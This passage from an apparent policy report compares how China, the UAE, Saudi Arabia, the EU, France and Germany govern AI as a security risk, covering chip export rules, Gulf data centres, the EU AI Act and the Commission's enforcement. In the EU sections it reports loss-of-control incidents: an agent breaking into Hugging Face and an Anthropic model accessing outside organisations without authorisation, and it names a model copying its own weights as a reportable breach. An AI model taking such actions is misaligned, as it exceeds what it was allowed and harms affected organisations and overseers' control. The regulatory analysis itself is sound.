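One reason to think the concern is real is Xi's speech in July 2026, when he attended China's main AI conference for the first time. He called for the world to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to the translation in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, has collected such statements going back to 2017. It wants an international agreement, so it has a reason to read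 them generously. Still, Xi's remarks carry unusual weight in China because officials throughout the system take their instructions from such speeches. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

Chinese experts have gone further than the leadership. In April the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University signed a statement in London with foreign colleagues including Yoshua Bengio. The statement warned that non-state groups with limited skills might acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year, according to a summary in Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a set of papers from Tsinghua's security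 studies centre, examines how terrorists could misuse powerful models and whether China and the United States could prevent it together. A scholar at Tongji University has argued for classing existential risks from AI as a national security issue, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. The need for such an argument suggests that the official list of national security issues, which already includes AI, did not clearly cover the most extreme dangers.

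Sceptics can point to a ranking by CAICT, a state think tank, that gave loss of control and AI self-awareness only "medium-low priority", as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports. CAICT considered the possible harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring. It might well rank these risks higher now, because the ranking predates the incidents of summer 2026 and version 3.0 of the framework treats some of the same behaviour as something models already do.

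The stronger sceptical evidence comes from sorting China's measures by legal force:

| Measure | Legal force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and testing of public models | Binding | Political control and ordinary consumer harms |
| Pressure on companies not to buy certain American chips | Binding in practice | Dependence |
| Registration before exporting listed AI technologies | Binding since October 2026 | Rivalry, with some misuse |
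| Ban on exporting AI malware technology | Proposed | Misuse |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | Law without specific duties for developers | General safety and development |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | All four risks |

The Chinese Communist Party has imposed mandatory measures where its rule or technological independence is at stake, but has mostly issued advice on the risk of losing control of AI. Its statements on AI safety also serve diplomacy. The same texts that warn about runaway AI also complain about closed models and export controls, and these complaints help China present itself to developing countries as the generous alternative to the United States.

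The warnings may still be sincere. China's leadership dislikes independent power, so it has good reason to fear a technology that nobody controls. A model that escapes a laboratory by hacking would threaten political security as well as public safety. The aim of political control and concern about frontier AI can therefore support each other. They would conflict only if reducing an extreme risk meant giving up something China wanted, such as faster AI development or the foreign users that open models attract.

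That conflict is most likely to arise over open weights. Webster concluded in August that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness against control, and the October proposal postponed the decision by giving officials a means of control without applying it. If a Chinese lab builds an open model with the hacking skill of GPT-6.2 Astra, the commerce ministry will have to decide whether to approve its release automatically.

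## The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has accepted that its AI will run on American chips and mostly American models, and it is trying to become too valuable a partner for Washington to cut off. China, by contrast, has responded to American control over advanced chips by doing without those chips where it can.

The UAE has roughly 11 million people, most of them foreign workers. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the seven emirates, began releasing the Falcon family of open models in 2023. An early version briefly led the public rankings of open models, but none has matched the American or Chinese frontier. The UAE is therefore an AI middle power, a state with no frontier developer of its own but some influence over how others use and regulate models. People mention it alongside the great powers because it has a great deal of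 money and electricity, which frontier developers need, and a government that can approve a vast data centre without years of planning disputes.

Peng Xiao, the head of the UAE's main AI company, G42, describes the country's AI ambition in terms of national power. At a Dubai conference in October 2026, he said the UAE had a chance to reinvent itself as an exporter of intelligence instead of energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*).

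### Sheikh Tahnoon's posts

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the president, links the country's AI industry to its security services. The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow* (2026) confirms that he was still national security adviser and deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi in October 2026. That same week he chaired a board meeting of MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس» لعام 2026* (2026). He also controls G42, a group that builds data centres, sells cloud computing and develops models. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026) also lists sovereign wealth and strategic ties with the United States among his responsibilities.

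MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. A minority stake gives the developers a reason to respond when Abu Dhabi contacts them, but it does not give Abu Dhabi a say over who may use a model in a crisis.

The same person is responsible for both the security services and G42, so a quarrel like the Pentagon's with Anthropic is hard to imagine. But this also means nobody in the security services is well placed to object if a G42 project creates a danger. The arrangement makes Emirati policy hard to assess too, since a new data centre may be a security measure, an investment, a family interest or, quite possibly, all three.

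### From Chinese suppliers to American ones

Emirati AI policy began as economic policy. In October 2017 the government appointed Omar Al Olama as the world's first minister of state for AI. In the national strategy that followed, the government planned to attract skilled people, improve public services and apply AI in industries such as energy, logistics and tourism, to make the country a world leader in AI by 2031. This strategy shows none of the five signs of recognition.

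AI became a security issue for the United Arab Emirates because of its supply chain. G42, founded in 2018, used Huawei equipment and held shares in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. American officials feared that advanced chips sold to G42, or knowledge gained from using them, would end up in China. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not keep working with both sides. By early 2024 its investment arm had sold its Chinese holdings.

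In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed an assurance agreement on security and responsible use, which the US and UAE governments had helped shape. In effect, G42 switched from depending on one foreign supplier to depending on another with better chips.

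The two governments made their own agreement in May 2025, when Donald Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" and a data centre campus that would be the largest outside the United States. According to a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE agreed, in return for Nvidia chips and other technology, to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

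### Planned and finished data centres

The first part of the campus, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, accounts for one-fifth of the planned power capacity. By early December 2026, buildings were ready for only a fifth of the cluster's capacity.

| Part of the project | Capacity | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First two buildings of Stargate UAE | 200 megawatts | Construction finished, commissioning under way |
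| Stargate UAE as a whole | 1 gigawatt | Under construction since 2025 |
| Full UAE–US AI Campus | 5 gigawatts | Planned, with the layout reportedly under revision |

The finished buildings thus make up 4 per cent of the plan, and they were not yet running. Khazna, G42's data centre company, was starting to test them and preparing the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna is due to deliver a separate 100-megawatt site in the emirate of Ajman.

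The full plan would be large even for an energy-rich country. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) calculates that the campus at full capacity could consume as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that Stargate UAE alone could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. If he is right, most of the campus's other four gigawatts would serve customers abroad, which fits Xiao's talk of exporting intelligence.

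### Chip licences and their conditions

Data centres need chips, and American law restricts who may have them. The 2025 agreement envisaged hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, but the Commerce Department at first released them slowly, one licence at a time. In September 2025 Microsoft received licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to its own Emirati data centres, on top of the equivalent of 21,500 approved under President Biden. In November the department allowed G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, a far more powerful chip, if it met strict security and reporting requirements. The Microsoft and G42 figures use different units, so they cannot be added directly. A rack of 72 GB300s draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so G42's whole allowance would need about 70 megawatts, around a third of what the first two buildings can supply.

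A new American rule replaced much of this system on July 10, 2026. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who can now receive advanced chips in the UAE, and on what terms:

| Recipient in the UAE | Terms |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed; state-owned companies and contractors do not share the exemption |
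| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence needed until April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| MGX | Licence needed, but the department intends to review applications "favorably" |
| Anyone else | Licence needed, unless the department adds the company to the approved list |

Other American rules still forbid certain uses and users, even for buyers approved under the exemption, and a seller who knows that chips are likely to be diverted remains liable. The department also keeps an export control officer in the country.

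The rule also moved the UAE into a group of countries that can obtain many sensitive military and industrial goods more easily. The others are NATO members and similar allies, and the UAE is the only one outside the multilateral export control agreements (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The Commerce Department justified the change by citing the UAE's export controls, its help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

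Under the condition in the second row of the table, G42 and Core42 keep their exemption after April 6, 2027 only if they "become U.S. companies" or win fresh approval. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that the rule does not define what becoming a U.S. company would involve. Ownership may be part of it. Five days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. Few governments that wanted sovereign AI would let their national champion become a foreign company, so if the sale goes ahead, it will show how much control over G42 Abu Dhabi is willing to give up for secure access.

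American critics think Washington has given away too much. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency company, and cited reports that technology might leak to China. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds it unclear what the United States got in return. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new system leaves no room for debate within the administration over supplying companies like G42. That is probably the main loss for American security officials, because they used to be able to ask about Chinese customers each time a licence application came in.

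The terms are generous to Abu Dhabi but easy to reverse. The Commerce Department issued the rule without public consultation and could presumably withdraw it the same way. American policy on AI exports also keeps changing. The department finalised another AI export rule in November, according to *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (Combs, 2026).

### The Iranian strikes of March 2026

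The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 showed that data centres in the UAE are vulnerable to military attack, a weakness that no licence could fix. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and in March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The reports are solid, since Amazon's own status updates still listed disrupted cloud services in the region six months later.

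In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map purportedly showing the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war. The American partnership that brought the UAE its chips also gave Iran a reason to target the buildings that would hold them.

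What the government changed afterwards is less certain, because the main account rests on six anonymous sources, among them an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. They told Reuters that officials had begun reviewing the plans soon after the first attacks. Instead of a single campus of 26 square kilometres, the project would probably become a network of sites across the country. The ideas under discussion included:

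- interceptors against drones and missiles, and equipment to jam them;
- blast-resistant concrete, with backup power and cooling;
- some facilities underground, and the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and north-east.

The first phase was to go ahead at its existing site, with some added protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review to meet the security standards for critical infrastructure. This statement is consistent with the sources' account but does not confirm it. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan, or what it would cost. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia abandoned its projects. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reported that state-backed firms kept building in Abu Dhabi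 after taking steps to protect their workers at the height of the fighting.

Spreading the sites out would make it harder to train large models. Training works best when tens of thousands of chips sit close together and exchange data constantly, although developers have been learning to train across several locations. Answering users' requests is much easier to divide among scattered buildings. A dispersed network would therefore suit Emirati ministries and foreign customers well, but would be a little less attractive to a company that wanted to train its next frontier model in the country.

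### What the Cyber Security Council says about AI

The UAE's Cyber Security Council, which coordinates national cyber defence, is the official body that warns most often about AI. Its head, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, said in August 2026 that AI was making attacks more sophisticated and harder to detect (Ata, *600,000 attacks a day*, Gulf News). On September 8 he repeated that AI had made attacks more complex, and stressed public awareness as part of the defence (*محمد الكويتي: الذكاء الاصطناعي زاد من تعقيد الهجمات السيبرانية*, Al Bayan, 2026). In November he explained how the country uses the latest AI tools to protect its networks, Al Bayan reported.

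His statistics need more caution than his warnings. Ata's article gives 600,000 blocked attacks a day, but one of its headlines says 416 attacks every second. The daily figure works out to about 416 a minute, while 416 a second would be about 36 million a day. By mid-September, *الكويتي: تصدينا لـ 640 ألف هجمة في يوم واحد* (Khalil, 2026) put the figure at 640,000 in a single day. Totals of this size usually include automated probes that any competent firewall blocks, and they do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not.

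A single case in Khalil's article is more informative. Al Kuwaiti disclosed an attempt to destroy the data of a major private infrastructure company that supports the government, and said defenders had stopped it. He did not publicly blame AI for the attempt. In November he said investigators had traced cyberattacks to 40 terrorist groups, with targets that included homes, farms and vehicles, but that statement was not about AI either (Ali, in *UAE uncovers 40 terrorist groups as hackers target homes and critical infrastructure*). The council plainly believes that AI helps attackers, but its published figures do not show by how much.

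### Which risks the state recognises

The UAE has put more money and effort into reducing dependence than into any other AI risk. It gave up Chinese suppliers, promised to invest in America and may sell part of G42 to keep its supply of chips. If the reports about air defences and mountain sites are right, it is also spending to protect data centres from attack, which is part of the same risk. Few states without a frontier developer have done as much.

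Yet the policy manages dependence without reducing it much. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi agreed to use OpenAI's products in government services and education (The National, *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education*, 2026). Five months earlier, American export controls had led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. A data centre near Abu Dhabi would not have kept them running for Emirati users. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a Chatham House paper, Bego (2026) describes governments that now see heavy reliance on foreign AI as a serious vulnerability and are looking for alternatives. The UAE shares this worry but has mainly responded by tying itself more closely to one supplier.

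In public statements, the UAE government recognises AI misuse mainly as a hacking risk. Al Kuwaiti's warnings come close to the first sign, though speeches and interviews carry less weight than a published threat assessment. There is less evidence of the other signs. The UAE was not a founding member of the international network of AI security institutes in 2024, and no Emirati laboratory has a public record of testing other companies' frontier models comparable to AISI's. The Cyber Security Council would presumably handle an attack by an AI agent, but it is not publicly known whether the council has agreed a procedure with the model developers.

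Legal power over developers is hard to use here as a sign that the government treats AI as a security risk, because the state hardly needs a statute to direct G42 when its national security adviser controls the company. That control gives officials plenty of influence over one domestic firm but none over OpenAI or Google. The most detailed public rules on who may use advanced chips in the UAE are American.

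Several official commitments suggest that Abu Dhabi also sees AI as a danger, not only as a source of power and a dependence to manage. The UAE signed the Bletchley Declaration on misuse and loss of control in 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it joined a ministerial statement on severe risks, including models that help with biological and chemical weapons or evade human oversight. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute both signed the voluntary safety commitments for companies at the summit, and in 2025 G42 published a framework for monitoring its models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities.

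Because of who controls G42, its promises are better evidence of Abu Dhabi's views than a promise by Google would be of the White House's. But these texts are all voluntary, most were drafted with many other signatories, and they are easy to sign. When Al Olama spoke about the risks of AI in October 2026, at the same conference as Xiao, the warning that made the news was about disruption to the public and private sectors, which is largely an economic concern. The view of AI as power and dependence therefore describes the state's spending and institutions well, but not everything Emirati officials believe.

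### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions, but AI is less closely tied to its security services. The kingdom's national champion, Humain, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the sovereign wealth fund that pays for much of the country's move away from oil. Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September that Humain planned more than six gigawatts of computing capacity, slightly above the Emirati target, and hoped to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. The United States gave Humain and G42 the same allowance of 35,000 chips in November 2025, but its July 2026 rule left Saudi Arabia out of the favoured group, so Humain did not gain G42's exemption. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to become the template if other Gulf states get comparable treatment. Saudi Arabia also signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul statement, and like the UAE it has put far more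 effort into obtaining chips than into testing what the models running on them can do.

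## The European Union, France and Germany

The European Union can fine OpenAI or order it to withdraw a model from the European market, which neither Britain nor the United Arab Emirates can do. But the Union has no spy agency, and its treaties leave national security to its 27 member states. Its executive, the European Commission, supervises frontier developers under a law written mainly for the single market. French and German security agencies study the threats from AI but have little legal power over the companies that build the models.

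### National security and public security

The Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". In 2023, for example, it was the Dutch government that restricted sales of ASML's advanced chipmaking machines through export licensing, although the machines matter to the whole continent.

The Union's 2024 AI Act follows the treaty by excluding AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The official reasoning, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, is that the treaty reserves these matters to member states and that international law is a better framework for military AI. Because of the word "exclusively", a general-purpose model that hospitals and banks use stays under the Act even if an army also buys it.

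Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal commentary, argues that the Act's exclusion of national security contradicts earlier European case law. In 2020, for example, the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applied when governments ordered phone companies to hand over data for national security. The commentary also predicts that national security will be hard to separate from public security, which the Act covers.

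The Act's rules for frontier models depend on that distinction. They concern "systemic risk", which the law defines as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could spread widely, harming public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk that a model helps a criminal shut down a power grid would fit this definition, and most governments would also call it a threat to national security. The Union can therefore regulate many of the risks that concern security services, provided it acts as a market regulator.

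### Duties on frontier developers

The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027. They cover any company that offers such a model in the Union, wherever the company is based. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Union is the only jurisdiction without a frontier developer that legally requires companies to evaluate the models they build.

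The Union counts as an AI middle power even though it has the French developer Mistral. Schwab and colleagues place Mistral below the frontier, which California law sets at 10^26 operations. The European threshold is a tenth of that, so a company below the frontier can still face the European duties.

The threshold may soon cover too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety rules assumed that the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or add tests of what a model can do, because a small office supervising hundreds of models will have less time for the few dangerous ones.

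### The Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how a developer should test for a dangerous ability. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides it. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission that it meets its legal duties in some other way. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

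According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber ability; and harmful manipulation. The chapter therefore covers misuse and loss of control, but not rivalry or dependence, which a market regulator could hardly ask a company to reduce.

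The work starts before the model is finished. A signatory writes a safety framework that divides each risk into tiers. For cyber ability, a low tier might be a model that helps an amateur write malware, and a high one a model that breaks into well-defended networks unaided. The framework describes the safeguards that each tier would require and estimates when the company's models will reach the next one. During development the company runs quick automated tests at set points, such as after a given amount of training. Before release it carries out a full assessment:

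1. It identifies the systemic risks that the model could create.
2. It analyses how likely and how severe each one is.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under its own criteria.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

The system's main weakness is that the company sets its own criteria in the third step. The Commission can challenge a lax standard, but no developer needs its approval to launch a model. In China, a public chatbot has to pass a review before launch, even if the review is mostly about politics.

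The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents are stricter than anything in the American accord of September 2026. A signatory has two days to make a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company; ten days for a death; and fifteen days for serious harm to people's health or rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission therefore has a good chance of hearing about an emergency early, but leading the response would mostly fall to national authorities.

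### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the Union amended the AI Act through a law usually called the Digital Omnibus. The law delayed the rules on high-risk uses but not those on frontier models, although many accounts describe it simply as a delay of the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not yet set up their supervisory bodies.

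| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment, policing and border control | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
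| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus weakened the Code in one respect. The Commission could previously approve a code through a formal legal act, giving it general validity across the Union. It can now only publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to the amending law, such codes have "limited legal effect" anyway and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the Act.

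But it strengthened the AI Office, which now supervises most AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models. For these systems, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the Union, copy its records, seal its offices during an inspection and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. Many of the rules it would enforce with these powers have been postponed, so the powers will matter more from late 2027.

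The exceptions follow the old division of responsibility, so national authorities still supervise AI systems that manage critical infrastructure and those provided by police and border agencies. If an AI system running a German power grid failed dangerously, German officials would supervise the system and EU officials would supervise the developer of the model inside it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

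The European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). In guidance on the new powers, the Commission describes informal talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for when those talks fail.

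The powers came days after the news that an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology firms, complained to Soares that Europe's response "has been silence". By September the Commission's tone had changed. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

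In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the first test of the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, adds that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

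Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents were being tested. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers is arguably operating in those conditions. The Code also commits its signatories to managing risks during development. If the companies' lawyers win this argument, the Union's rules will have a large gap at the stage where most of the summer's loss-of-control incidents occurred.

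Staff numbers are the other constraint. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 employees in July, including 38 on its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. The experts who drafted the safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the safety team alone. They pointed to the British institute, which recruits in person in California and pays technical staff well above normal government rates. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

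In 2025 the office offered contracts worth about €9 million to bring in some of the expertise it lacked for assessing the Code's four risks and testing agents. Its interests have since moved closer to those of a security agency. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on November 16, 2026, the office briefed the Act's advisory forum on an action plan for cybersecurity and AI, recent incidents, and the automation of AI research.

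Even so, the office relies on what developers tell it, its own tests and public information. It cannot run cyber operations or order a national intelligence service to share what it knows about a planned AI-assisted attack. Its powers also do little to reduce dependence on American models, because the Commission, like a British minister, cannot make an American company supply one. European bodies have encountered this problem when seeking access to restricted cyber models.

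### France

France and Germany tried to soften the rules that the AI Office now enforces. In November 2023, in the final negotiations on the Act, they joined Italy in proposing that developers of large models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France wanted to protect Mistral, and Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha. Chatham House says French and German lobbying weakened the requirements. The duties on the most capable models were still binding.

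France has nevertheless put AI evaluation closer to its security services than most countries have. In January 2025 it created INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. The institute is steered jointly by the economy ministry's directorate for business and the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which coordinates security policy for the prime minister. One of its official tasks is to analyse "systemic risks in the field of national security". "Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term for dangers from frontier AI. The Act excludes national security, but a national government is free to apply the term there.

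INESIA is a federation without a separate legal identity. It draws on four existing bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, which is part of the SGDSN;
- Inria, the national computer science institute;
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing;
- PEReN, a government team of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms.

Setting up INESIA this way was quick and cheap, and it gives French officials access to cyber specialists and experienced product testers. INESIA has joined international exercises to test AI agents, but it has no public record comparable to the British institute's. It also cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. The Commission can, so INESIA's expertise would be most useful to the Commission's AI Office.

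Official assessments of the cyber threat can become outdated quickly. Early in 2026, ANSSI reported that attackers were using generative AI to write malware and deceptive messages, but that no AI system had shown it could carry out every step of a cyberattack by itself. Within months, Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack. ANSSI's judgement was reasonable at the time, but it would be a poor guide to France's position at the end of the year.

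French spending has focused more on reducing dependence on foreign technology. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the military and related public bodies access to Mistral's models, run on French infrastructure. Mistral is also a partner in a planned 1.4-gigawatt data centre campus near Paris, along with the state investment bank Bpifrance, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. The project is meant to give France more control over its AI, but it still needs American chips and Emirati money. Bego observes that governments pursuing such independence may accept higher costs and less mature technology. An older model under French control may well be a good trade-off for a ministry that wants to summarise classified documents, but it would be a worse one for finding software flaws before an attacker with the best available model does.

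### Germany

Germany has spread the subject across more offices. Its first National Security Strategy, published in June 2023, treats AI mainly as a dependence risk, one of several technologies in which the country and Europe should avoid relying too heavily on others. The strategy came out five months before the Bletchley summit and contains no programme for frontier models. In August 2025 the cabinet created a National Security Council in the chancellor's office. Its remit covers security in general, but it could coordinate a response to a serious AI incident.

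Germany's main technical agency is the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which belongs to the interior ministry. In an April 2024 study of AI and cyber threats, the BSI found that language models were improving fraudulent messages and lowering the skill an attacker needed. It did not expect AI agents to be able to compromise any chosen network on their own in the near future. AISI's Zero Energy results, from thirty-one months later, nearly contradict this, so the BSI study is no longer a safe basis for planning.

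The BSI has also worked with its French counterpart, for example on advice about AI programming assistants in 2024. Such advice helps an office use a model securely but does not measure how dangerous the model is. Germany's Cyberagentur, which funds security research for the defence and interior ministries, runs a research competition called HEGEMON. The competition develops ways to evaluate whether generative models are good enough for security work, and it does not measure how dangerous they are either.

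At the start of 2026, Germany had no state institute devoted to testing frontier models. The German Aerospace Center has an Institute for AI Safety and Security, but it mostly studies dependable AI for uses such as aviation and transport. France was one of the ten members that founded the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, while Germany took part only through the EU.

Germany's choice of supervisor for the AI Act also suggests that it sees AI as more of a market problem than a security one. The government plans to give the leading role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, energy and post. The agency is a sensible choice for enforcing rules on products and services, but it has little reason to know what the intelligence services think of a new model. The Commission would deal with the model's developer anyway.

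Germany, like France, has been most active on the risk of depending on suppliers outside the European Union. In November 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron hosted a summit in Berlin on European digital sovereignty, where the two governments backed a plan by Mistral and the German software company SAP to supply AI to public administrations. Germany is relying on a French developer, but courts in the Union can enforce the contract, and an American president cannot suspend it with an export order.

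### The Brussels Effect

European officials hoped the AI Act would also change how companies behave outside Europe. The Union's privacy law did this in 2018, when many firms found it easier to apply European standards everywhere than to run two systems. Scholars call this the Brussels Effect. If it works for frontier AI, the Union's lack of security agencies will matter less, because safeguards the Commission requires would also protect people in Brazil or Japan.

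Chatham House thinks the effect "has yet to materialize in AI". It argues that governments which might have copied the Act now care more about attracting American or Chinese investment and getting access to technology, and question why a bloc with few frontier companies should write the rules for them. The Union has also moved towards "competitiveness", partly because it fears American retaliation. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different digital law, Donald Trump accused the Union of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

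In a 2026 paper summarised by Schwab and colleagues, Christoph makes the more technical objection that AI rules are easier to split by market than privacy rules were. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. The expensive part is building the model, so keeping two sets of paperwork costs little. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because the required safeguards may eventually change the model itself.

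The opposing argument, which Schwab and colleagues attribute to a 2025 paper by Iradukunda, starts from that exception. The Code's safety measures apply to the model, not to a particular product built on it. Training a separate European version would be very expensive, so a company that has signed the Code will in practice follow it everywhere. If Anthropic trains a model to refuse help with a pathogen to satisfy the Commission, the model will refuse users in Nairobi as well as in Munich.

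This reply is convincing for testing and for safeguards that developers train into a model. A biological risk assessment is equally valid wherever the user lives, so nobody would repeat it for each country. But many safeguards sit outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests and checks on who may use a cyber tool, and a company can vary these by region. It can also release a model late in Europe or not at all, and figures from the Centre for the Governance of AI suggest that this sometimes happens.

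It is also hard to tell how much of the signatories' conduct is due to the Code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before it existed, and its drafters borrowed heavily from them. The Code may have done more to stop companies from quietly dropping their promises than to make them adopt new ones. Keeping companies to their existing promises is still valuable when competition gives them reasons to hurry.

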